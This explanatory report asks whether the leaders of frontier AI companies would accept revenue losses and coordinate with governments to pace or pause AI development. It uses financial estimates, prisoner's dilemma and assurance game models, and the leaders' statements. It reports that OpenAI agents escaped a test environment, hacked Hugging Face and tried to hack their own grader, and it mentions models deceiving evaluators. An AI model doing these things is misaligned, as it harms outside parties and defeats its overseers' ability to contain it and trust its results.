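# Would the leaders of AI companies accept losses and work with governments to halt a dangerous technology?

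## What AI company leaders are being asked to give up

Only a handful of companies, known as frontier developers, train the most capable AI models. Several of their leaders have said publicly that the technology could do catastrophic harm, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow down. Companies that did so would lose money and perhaps their place in the market, and much of the benefit would depend on rivals and governments joining in. The leaders say they would slow down if others did, but critics expect commercial pressure to keep them from doing so. Some people think companies should not be organising a slowdown at all.

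### The companies and the people who run them

Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. In November 2026 it sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*).

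OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is also a public benefit corporation. It is still privately held, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) put the company's value at $1.25 trillion in early November and reported that it plans to list its shares in 2027.

Google DeepMind, which builds the Gemini models, belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs daily operations and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The decision to stop a Gemini model would therefore probably fall to Pichai, who is also responsible for the search and advertising business.

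Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta, which pays for its AI work out of advertising. Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought his AI company, xAI, in February 2026. The division became SpaceXAI in July, and in October Musk suggested the name SpaceXSI (Lange, 2026, *Elon Musk Is Renaming SpaceX's AI Arm for the Third Time*). SpaceX's AI segment had third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion, some of it from leasing computing capacity to two rivals, Anthropic and Google (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). If those two trained less, Musk might lose leasing income but also face less competition.

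### What "halt" can mean

Strictly, halting a technology means stopping the training or release of a model or class of models, either permanently or until somebody judges it safe. People also use the word for much less drastic measures.

The mildest request is that a company not sell a model it has finished. Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in common software for nearly two decades. A company that withholds a model gives up sales but can still use the model internally, including for research into the next one. AI systems already do a growing share of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and withholding a model from sale does not by itself slow this.

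Stopping a training run interrupts development at an earlier stage. In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

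Pacing means slowing AI progress without stopping it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress"; companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. The main proposed tool is a waiting period. In November Amodei proposed a law requiring a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. Anthropic is starting with a 14-day wait of its own "as an experiment". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that the company is also delaying its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

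A pause is a general stop to frontier development for a limited time. In June Anthropic asked for a globally coordinated mechanism that would make a pause possible, not for a pause itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to seek a deal with China, and resuming slowly only if China is determined to race regardless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström compares the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Anthropic's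 offer amounts to slowing to 85 km/h when the driver ought to stop.

Neither critic's argument requires a permanent ban on any kind of system. Lifland would allow even the most dangerous systems once people know with high confidence how to build them safely. Amodei comes closest to discussing a permanent ban in a parenthetical remark, where he says he believes safe AI is possible and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He does not say there what evidence would change his mind.

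The length of an announced delay is a poor guide to how much time it would gain. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every model improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would delay it by about two weeks. The estimate for the six-week pretraining delay is only two or three days, though the group suspects its model understates the effect. The six-week delay gains less than the 14-day wait because it happens only once and research continues meanwhile, while the wait applies again with each new model. These estimates are medians from very wide distributions, and the group favours a much longer slowdown.

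A six-week delay hurts a company most when it delays alone, because competitors keep training. Unilateral restraint means holding back regardless of what rivals do. Anthropic's 14-day wait is unilateral, as is its promise to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access. A conditional commitment takes effect only if rivals, or other countries, do the same. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress would need cooperation among companies, and he says some forms of it are legally difficult without government support. Restraint required by law needs no trust between rivals, since everyone within reach of the law faces the same rule.

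### The money at stake

Anthropic's share sale obliged it to publish its accounts, so its position is the easiest to work out. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, took the figures from its securities filing. Revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up about 47% from $11.6 billion in the second. Suppose that Anthropic grew at the same rate for one more quarter:

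$17 billion × 1.47 ≈ $25 billion

$25 billion − $17 billion = $8 billion

A hold that froze revenue for that quarter would forgo about $8 billion. This is a calculation, not a forecast. The loss would be smaller if existing products kept growing without a new model. Growth was also already slowing, from about 144% in the previous quarter. If it dropped again by the same proportion, to about 15%, the next quarter's revenue would be $19.6 billion and the freeze would cost only $2.6 billion. But customers might leave for a rival's newer model, and revenue would then fall instead of staying flat.

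A longer freeze would cost disproportionately more. Four more quarters of 47% quarterly growth would bring in about $195 billion in total, against $68 billion if revenue stayed at its third-quarter level. A year's freeze would therefore forgo about $127 billion, roughly 16 times as much as a one-quarter freeze. Growth that fast is unlikely to last a year, but the way losses accumulate helps explain why a leader might accept a short delay and resist a long one.

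Anthropic could probably afford the short hold. The $8 billion it would give up is about 5% of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before the share sale. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, which it attributes mainly to the high price of computing capacity on short contracts. A training hold might let it rent less capacity.

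Anthropic's long-term spending commitments are a harder problem. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is some 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments outside that total. If a hold stopped the data centres from training new models, they could still serve existing customers, but Anthropic signed for them expecting to be far larger than it is now.

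OpenAI has made a similar bet with weaker growth. Deutscher cites a July report of more than $665 billion in chip and data-centre commitments. That is again about 13 years of revenue at the current rate of about $50 billion a year. The rate was the same at the end of November as two months earlier, and quarterly results were nearly 20% below the company's own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

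Shareholders could lose more than a quarter's sales. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, a fall of just over half a percent in its share price would wipe out $8 billion. The losses would also spread beyond the companies. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI, and a government that ordered a halt would be held responsible for the effect on people's savings.

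### Why slowing alone looks like a bad bet

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in the summer of 2026 asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". A small table illustrates the problem with two companies that each choose to slow or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are one company's total payoff, including its share of any disaster. They are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

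| | The other company slows | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company slows | 3 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 or 2 | 1 |

If both slow, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 1, and a company that slows alone gets nothing. Everything turns on the payoff for racing alone. Call the chance that the other company slows *p*, and suppose first that racing alone pays 4:

Racing: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

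Slowing: 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*

Racing comes out ahead by exactly 1 whatever the value of *p*. Both companies therefore race and get 1 each, though both would have preferred 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that racing alone pays only 2:

Racing: 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*

Slowing: 3*p*

Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, or when *p* is above one half. A company that thinks its rival is 70% likely to slow expects 2.1 from slowing and 1.7 from racing. At 40%, it expects 1.2 from slowing and 1.4 from racing, so it races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each side wants to slow down if it is confident enough that the other will.

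Axios describes the AI companies' situation as the classic prisoner's dilemma: everyone may be safer slowing together, but whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both games share these features, but they differ in whether a leader would rather win alone than be safe together. For a leader who thinks the first company to build a far more capable system will take the whole market, the payoff for winning alone is 4. Amodei writes that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If he believes that a careless winner would suffer from this too, his payoff for winning alone should be closer to 2.

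The two games also need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company does better by racing even if its rival is certain to slow down, so reassurance doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. With these numbers, a law could change them enough by imposing any penalty for racing greater than 1. In the assurance game, it may be enough for companies to be able to check on each other, which is why Amodei treats embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

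The assurance game becomes harder with more companies. Suppose a company benefits from slowing only if all four of its rivals slow too, and each rival is 80% likely to do so, independently of the rest. The chance that all four slow is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Each would have to be about 84% likely to slow for that chance to exceed 50%. Real companies watch one another, so their choices are not independent. One company's visible restraint could raise the odds that others slow, and one convincing defector could lower them just as fast.

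### How much each kind of evidence is worth

Much depends on how leaders would act in a situation they have not yet faced, so it helps to be strict about what counts as evidence.

Leaders' statements are the weakest evidence of what they would do. Altman says that pacing is "in everyone's interest", and Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if safety proved impossible, but such statements are easy to make and the speaker decides when they apply. They are still some evidence, because staff and journalists can quote them back to the speaker later.

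A written promise is better, since outsiders can compare it with what the company does, and it is more useful the more exact it is. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a fixed length, although the company must still judge which models advance the frontier and so trigger it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed in September, is a single page that asks for outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It has no legal force. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

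Sacrifices are stronger evidence still, because they show what a company will give up money, time or position for. But it is hard to establish that the loss was real and that safety was the reason for it. Altman said that OpenAI would put off its share listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, and a company with flat sales may have other reasons to wait. Anthropic's training delay looks like a plainer sacrifice, but Parekh notes that its shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but it suggests that investors saw no great loss in the plan, and perhaps that a reputation for caution has a market value. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this requires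 a sacrifice, sometimes does not, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances. A forced sacrifice reveals much less about what a leader would choose freely.

Binding arrangements are the strongest evidence because they still hold if a leader has a change of mind or is replaced. Someone outside the management must be able to enforce them. Governance terms such as those in Anthropic's filing qualify only to the extent that a person with different interests can use them against the chief executive. A law could go further, and Amodei proposes one that would let the government block a model's release as well as its training or use inside the company. Asking for such a law is still only a statement, but spending money and political favour to get it passed would mean giving something up. Once the law was in force, companies would have to obey it whether or not they had meant what they said.

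## The company leaders' view: we will slow down if others do

Several companies can build frontier models. The leaders argue that if one of them decides the technology is too dangerous and stops, its rivals will probably build much the same models a little later. The public would then be hardly any safer, and might be less safe if the company that stopped was the most careful one.

Amodei gives a further reason for staying in the race, which he calls the "Race to the Top". In his November essay, he says that when somebody joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take much more interest in the practice. He thinks the effect is strongest when Anthropic leads the field, so a company that stopped training would presumably lose much of its influence over the rest. But he concedes that being ahead "also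 accelerates the field". Mowshowitz thinks the harm from this outweighs the benefit, because Anthropic's example draws other companies into the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), while the safety practices they copy are, in his view, "still woefully inadequate".

The same reasoning applies between countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China, because beyond that point projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party "will pull ahead". Axios had already reported in July a fear among American labs and policymakers that slowing alone would give China the lead, since its open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, were closing the gap.

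Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot just stop while China continues, but argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. A country can be ahead on some capabilities and behind on others. Bauschard also asks how a marginal advantage in models would become military domination when military power also depends on manufacturing, energy and alliances. If a narrow Chinese lead would be a nuisance rather than a disaster, American companies could safely slow down more than Amodei allows.

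### From rejecting a pause to asking for a slowdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Pichai and Hassabis rejected the idea. Pichai told the podcast *Hard Fork* that he saw no way to pause effectively without governments.

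Musk signed the letter and announced xAI less than four months later. (Berkowitz's statement that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier calls for a slowdown overlooks this signature.) The two actions look inconsistent, but Musk could defend them on the grounds that the letter asked every laboratory to pause, none did, and holding back alone would have achieved little. Anyone who makes a conditional commitment can later use the same defence, so such a commitment is weak evidence of what they will do.

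Amodei was sceptical about halting AI for longer than his recent essays might suggest. In an earlier interview he called stopping the technology "just not possible", partly because America's adversaries would carry on and partly because even a slight proposal would set "many trillions of dollars of capital" against him. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he still doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Hassabis, asked there whether he would support a pause if everyone joined, said "I think so". According to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, the AI leaders' message that week was that a slowdown would probably be better for everyone.

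Over the summer the leaders began to ask for ways to slow down. Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to pause. When employees across the industry petitioned Washington in July for tools to pace development, Amodei signed too, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI might need to pace its work so that society had time "to harden around these new capability levels", according to The AI Report's *AI leaders call for slowdown*. Hassabis had already called for an international standards body for AI models, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea. In early September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has grasped the stakes. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted him as one of a growing number of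 executives and researchers who thought they could not safely slow the race on their own.

### The essay of 12 September 2026

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a Saturday, four days after Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned with a public warning that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Nolan reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (2026) that current employees supported Coxon. One of them, the safety lead Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

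The first of Amodei's two reasons for changing his mind is the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, and that if left unchecked, this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that he made the same point on television, calling the exponential growth a "warning sign that we need to slow down".

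Amodei's second reason is the OpenAI breach in which AI agents attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, which had nothing to do with their task, and they also tried to hack into the program that graded their performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worries about what would happen if later, much more capable agents behaved as badly. He adds that similar, less severe incidents had occurred elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

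Amodei writes that in 2023 he could not answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of that period could not act coherently as agents, and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Studying them for those dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do show such behaviour, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong. He believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

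This is a good answer to the question, but it supports a full pause as well as the pacing Amodei prefers. Researchers could study today's models just as well, and for longer, if companies trained no new ones. In November he gave other reasons for preferring pacing to a pause: authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are large, and he believes companies can build it safely.

#### The three steps

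Amodei's first step is for every frontier company to host embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished model. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Nolan adds that Anthropic's evaluators get the same access as its risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without the company having editorial control. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

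In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government support where the law would otherwise prevent such an agreement.

The third step is an agreement with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei ranks the possible agreements by difficulty. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement that everyone tests models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder to reach, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. He argues that a country that goes from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" loses little of its strategic advantage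 and might be much safer.

The second step may not yield as much time as Amodei hopes for. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are eight months ahead of China's and that Chinese developers do not slow down:

Lead after slowing by 6 months: 8 − 6 = 2 months

Lead after slowing by 12 months: 8 − 12 = −4 months

Under Amodei's rule, companies in democracies could then delay by at most eight months, much less than the "year or two" that he thinks would make a great difference. They could do this only once, because slowing down uses up their lead. The United States could try to lengthen its lead, and Amodei wants it to maintain export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. China could also slow down, but he expects this third step to be the hardest. So unless the American lead is longer than a year, the benefit he describes depends on China slowing down or the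 chip controls succeeding.

#### Nine hours of endorsements

By Berkowitz's timeline, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington, and an hour later Musk quoted it on X and wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the rest of his post, in which he called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and said "we will do the same". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote, "The details need working through, but the direction is correct".

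In their posts, Altman, Hassabis and Musk did not accept any particular limit on how fast their companies' models would improve. Altman made one definite promise, on evaluators. Hassabis approved of a direction, and by then he no longer ran Google DeepMind from day to day. Musk's three words could refer to any part of the essay. Axios went further than the posts did when it presented this as the four biggest AI labs endorsing a slower pace, even if it hurt them.

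The timing also makes the posts weaker evidence. The midterm elections were 51 days away, legislators were asking for Congress to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown "not on its terms". David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. The leaders may well have been sincere, since the incidents that alarmed Congress had also alarmed their own researchers. But a leader who cared only about heading off a harsher law would have had reason to write the same posts.

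### What each leader has offered

Altman went further in interviews than in his post. He spoke to Fortune's editor-in-chief the day before the essay appeared (Shontell, 2026, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*). Asked about the delayed share listing, he said "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He also told the magazine that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune, 2026, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*). And he said the company did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. If he meant this to include slowing down, OpenAI's restraint does not depend on its rivals, but he may have meant only that it could continue ordinary safety work.

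Zuckerberg rejects this approach, telling NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination" (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). He thinks each lab should take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem. He argues that companies already have enough reason to do this, because nobody wants an agent that disobeys its user and because companies face "significant liability" for harm. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he wrote that Meta held back its own Muse agent for several months to make it safe and secure, without calling for everyone else to do the same first.

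Zuckerberg is the leader most opposed to a joint slowdown, but he also says most plainly that a company should stop without waiting for others. However, the incentives he relies on address only some of the dangers. Customers will avoid an agent that ignores their instructions, but they have much less reason to avoid one that serves them well and also helps to build a successor nobody can control. Zuckerberg does say that Meta puts the significant majority of its computing power into serving people and not into recursive self-improvement. In August he told Axios that he was "more worried about centralization", meaning a world where only a few people, businesses or countries have the most powerful AI, than about the specific dangers that others discuss. Someone with that view could see an agreement among the leading companies as a danger in itself.

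The table compares the public statements of the six leaders.

| Leader | What he has said he would accept | On what condition | Cost he has named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Embedded evaluators | None | Some revenue and some of Anthropic's lead, in past decisions; no figure |
| | Limits on the rate of progress | Cooperation among companies, with government support | |
| | A pause | A verifiable global freeze that includes China | |
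| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Embedded evaluators; pacing in general | None stated | No share listing in 2026 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | A pause | Everyone joins | None |
| | The "direction" of Amodei's plan | The details "need working through" | |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | A six-month pause (2023); agreement with Amodei's essay (2026) | In 2023, that all labs pause; none stated in 2026 | None |
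| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Slowing or pausing Meta's own work; no joint slowdown | Meta itself finds a problem | Several months' delay to the Muse agent |
| Sundar Pichai, Alphabet | No promise to slow or pause | In 2023, thought governments would have to be involved | None |

The last column has the fewest entries, and the losses it does list are in the past or are delays that may have suited the company anyway. Nobody in the table has said how much future revenue he would give up, or for how long. Pichai's row is the emptiest, although he would probably have to approve a halt at Google, so Hassabis's "I think so" does not commit Google or Pichai.

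One reason is that the leaders do not expect a joint slowdown to hurt much. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Three days later, at a Salesforce conference, he said that even under a theoretical freeze companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value (quoted in Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). Taken literally, this means that the value people get from AI could grow 10 to 20 times with no better models than today's. That is a rough estimate made on stage, but even if the possible growth is only half as large, a freeze that covered every company would cost the industry far less than current growth rates suggest. A freeze would still be ruinous for a company that froze alone, because its customers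 would move to better models.

That is a real argument for acting together, but it also means that joining such a slowdown would not show that a leader was willing to accept heavy losses. If all the companies slow down by the same amount, they keep their relative positions and go on selling their existing products. A leader might willingly agree to that and still refuse to stop if only his company would bear the loss, or if an agreement required the leading company to give up its lead.

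### Could the conditions ever be met?

Outsiders could judge when a company should keep a conditional promise only if they knew which other companies have to act, what they have to do, for how long, and who confirms it. For example, a company might say that it will start no training run above a stated amount of computing power for six months, once outside evaluators confirm that four named rivals have done the same. None of the statements in the table is this definite.

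Lawfare quotes a written pledge from a company it describes as market-leading. The company says it expects that it would "slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers at or near the frontier" did so in a verifiable manner. But it only "expects" that it would act, and it does not say how close to the frontier a rival must be before its refusal counts. If the phrase covers a Chinese developer several months behind, that developer's refusal would be enough to free all the others to continue. The condition could be met this year if only the two or three leading American companies count.

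Meta's progress has made this ambiguity more important, because each company that catches up is another whose consent the others may demand. In October Meta released models that put it among the leaders. Forlini (2026), in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues that this ends any hope of pacing, since coordination fails if one party does not comply and Zuckerberg wants to go faster. That claim is too strong, because one holdout ruins an agreement only if the others would rather race than let it gain on them. A company with a comfortable lead might tolerate a slower rival outside the deal. A law would also bind Meta whatever Zuckerberg thinks of coordination.

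Amodei's conditions for a pause are stricter than his conditions for pacing. In November he dismissed a pause as infeasible and undesirable. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that in early December he said he would support one if it were a verifiable global freeze that included China, and warned against delays by the United States alone. The two statements are compatible if he thinks nobody can arrange such a freeze, but then his offer commits him to very little. A global freeze would address his fear that authoritarian states will build AI first, but his other two reasons for opposing a pause, the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, would remain.

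The chance of meeting the China condition depends on how much a freeze would have to cover and what counts as proof. Amodei's list of possible agreements suggests that he sees some chance of the easier ones, and in November he welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. But neither country could use the hotline to verify that the other's data centres had stopped training. Inspectors would need some access to the computers for that. American companies are now letting evaluators in, but Amodei's plan for China includes no equivalent.

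Amodei promised to stop if he ever lost his belief in safe AI, and he attached no condition about rivals. As worded, this is the strongest promise any of the leaders has made, but it covers a narrow case. It would not require a halt if he thought a particular model was dangerous but still believed that safe AI was possible in general. If a test showed that a new Claude model was deceiving its evaluators, for example, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that it had trained this model badly and should train the next one better. Amodei's position is that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, and Mowshowitz observes that he "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. To change his mind, Amodei would have to decide that the company's founding idea was wrong, and most founders would resist that conclusion for a long time, however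 honest they were.

Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. The July petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), says the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier, and a company can hardly name an inspector before an inspection system exists. But leaders can be exact about capabilities, as Amodei is in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, with all the tools of a person who works at a computer. A leader could set a threshold like that, say what the company would do on reaching it, and name the rivals it would expect to do the same.

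Having evaluators inside the companies is the closest thing to a condition that they could meet soon. If Anthropic and OpenAI both keep their word, the evaluators will be able to confirm whether each company has slowed down. Neither company could then give uncertainty about the other as its reason for carrying on, though both could still point to Meta or China.

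## The critics' view: commercial pressure will win

If evaluators ever confirm that Anthropic and OpenAI have both slowed down, critics expect each company to cite a different rival as its reason to speed up again. Most of these critics take the danger at least as seriously as the leaders do. Some believe the leaders are sincere but competition stops them from acting on their fears. Others believe the leaders put commercial ambition first.

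### Alarm has led to more AI companies

Musk, Altman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015, the year after Google bought DeepMind. That May, in an email that Musk's later lawsuit made public, Altman had told Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI anyway, so it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In 2021 Amodei and other OpenAI staff left to start Anthropic, which has pitched itself ever since as the more responsible developer, according to Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board, announced xAI in 2023, a few months after he signed the letter asking for a pause. Critics draw an argument from this history:

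1. The founders of each company thought that the existing developers could not be trusted with a dangerous technology.
2. They also thought that somebody would build it whether or not they did.
3. A company has little influence over how others build AI unless its own models are among the best, so each new company had to join the race.
4. Each new company gave the others one more rival to fear.
5. Therefore, when people who believe the second premise become alarmed, they tend to build more AI. Their alarm is not evidence that they will stop.

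Three companies are a small sample, and a list of AI companies leaves out the many alarmed people who became academics or campaigners, or left the field. So the history does not show that fear of AI generally leads people to build it. But this report is about the people who now run these companies, and they did respond to fear by building.

The new companies, including Anthropic, also made an agreement harder to reach. According to the campaign group Stop The AI Race, Amodei said at Davos in January that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race. If each rival is again 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all of them slow is 80% for a company with one rival and 41% for a company with four.

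Amodei's answer is the "Race to the Top", his claim that a careful leading company makes the others more careful. In his November essay, he says this means leading by example, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He thinks this works to some extent even for a company that is not in the lead, and he believes the industry can be safer with Anthropic in it than without.

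The embedded evaluators are a good recent example of a practice that spread, since Altman promised to admit them hours after Amodei made the same promise. But hosting evaluators costs a company very little compared with delaying a model. To defeat the critics' argument, Amodei would need examples of expensive practices that spread, and their benefit would have to outweigh the speed that Anthropic added to the race by competing in it. This may be impossible to settle, because nobody knows how fast or how carefully other companies would have moved without Anthropic.

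### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned four days before Amodei's first essay, was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had considered Anthropic the more cautious of the two, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

Coxon wrote about why people who fear AI keep building it. He said that many at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Amodei rejects a similar reading of the Race to the Top. Both men may be describing the company accurately, since a strategy of leading by example could easily feel like an ordinary race to the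 people who train the models.

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, similarly said in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). He added that more senior employees are more concerned. If he is right, frightening the leaders further would probably achieve little.

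Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, describes the situation as a trap rather than hypocrisy. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure on it, though he had not called it fake. He also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone, and he called entering the "endgame" "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack".

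Yet Coxon was more hopeful than many of the people who quote him. He called himself "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more viable. He had doubts about the global race, and said that preventing it might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. His resignation is a reason to doubt that any company will stop alone, but he did not rule out that several would slow down together.

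### If they agree, why don't they just slow down?

When AI employees petitioned Washington in July for help with pacing, the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop" (The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The objection is stronger when it concerns several leaders at once:

1. Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all endorsed slowing down.
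2. Each of them runs a leading American developer or has great influence over one.
3. Four people who want the same thing and can talk to each other should be able to agree on terms.
4. They have not announced any joint limit on training or on the rate of progress.
5. Therefore, either they want a slowdown less than they say, or something other than their own wishes prevents it.

The companies are usually said to face a prisoner's dilemma, which explains why none of the four stops alone but not why they do not meet and work out a deal. In an assurance game, where each company would prefer to stop if the others did, a meeting and some way to check on each other might be enough. A leader who calls such talks pointless is therefore implying that he would break an agreement or that he expects a rival to.

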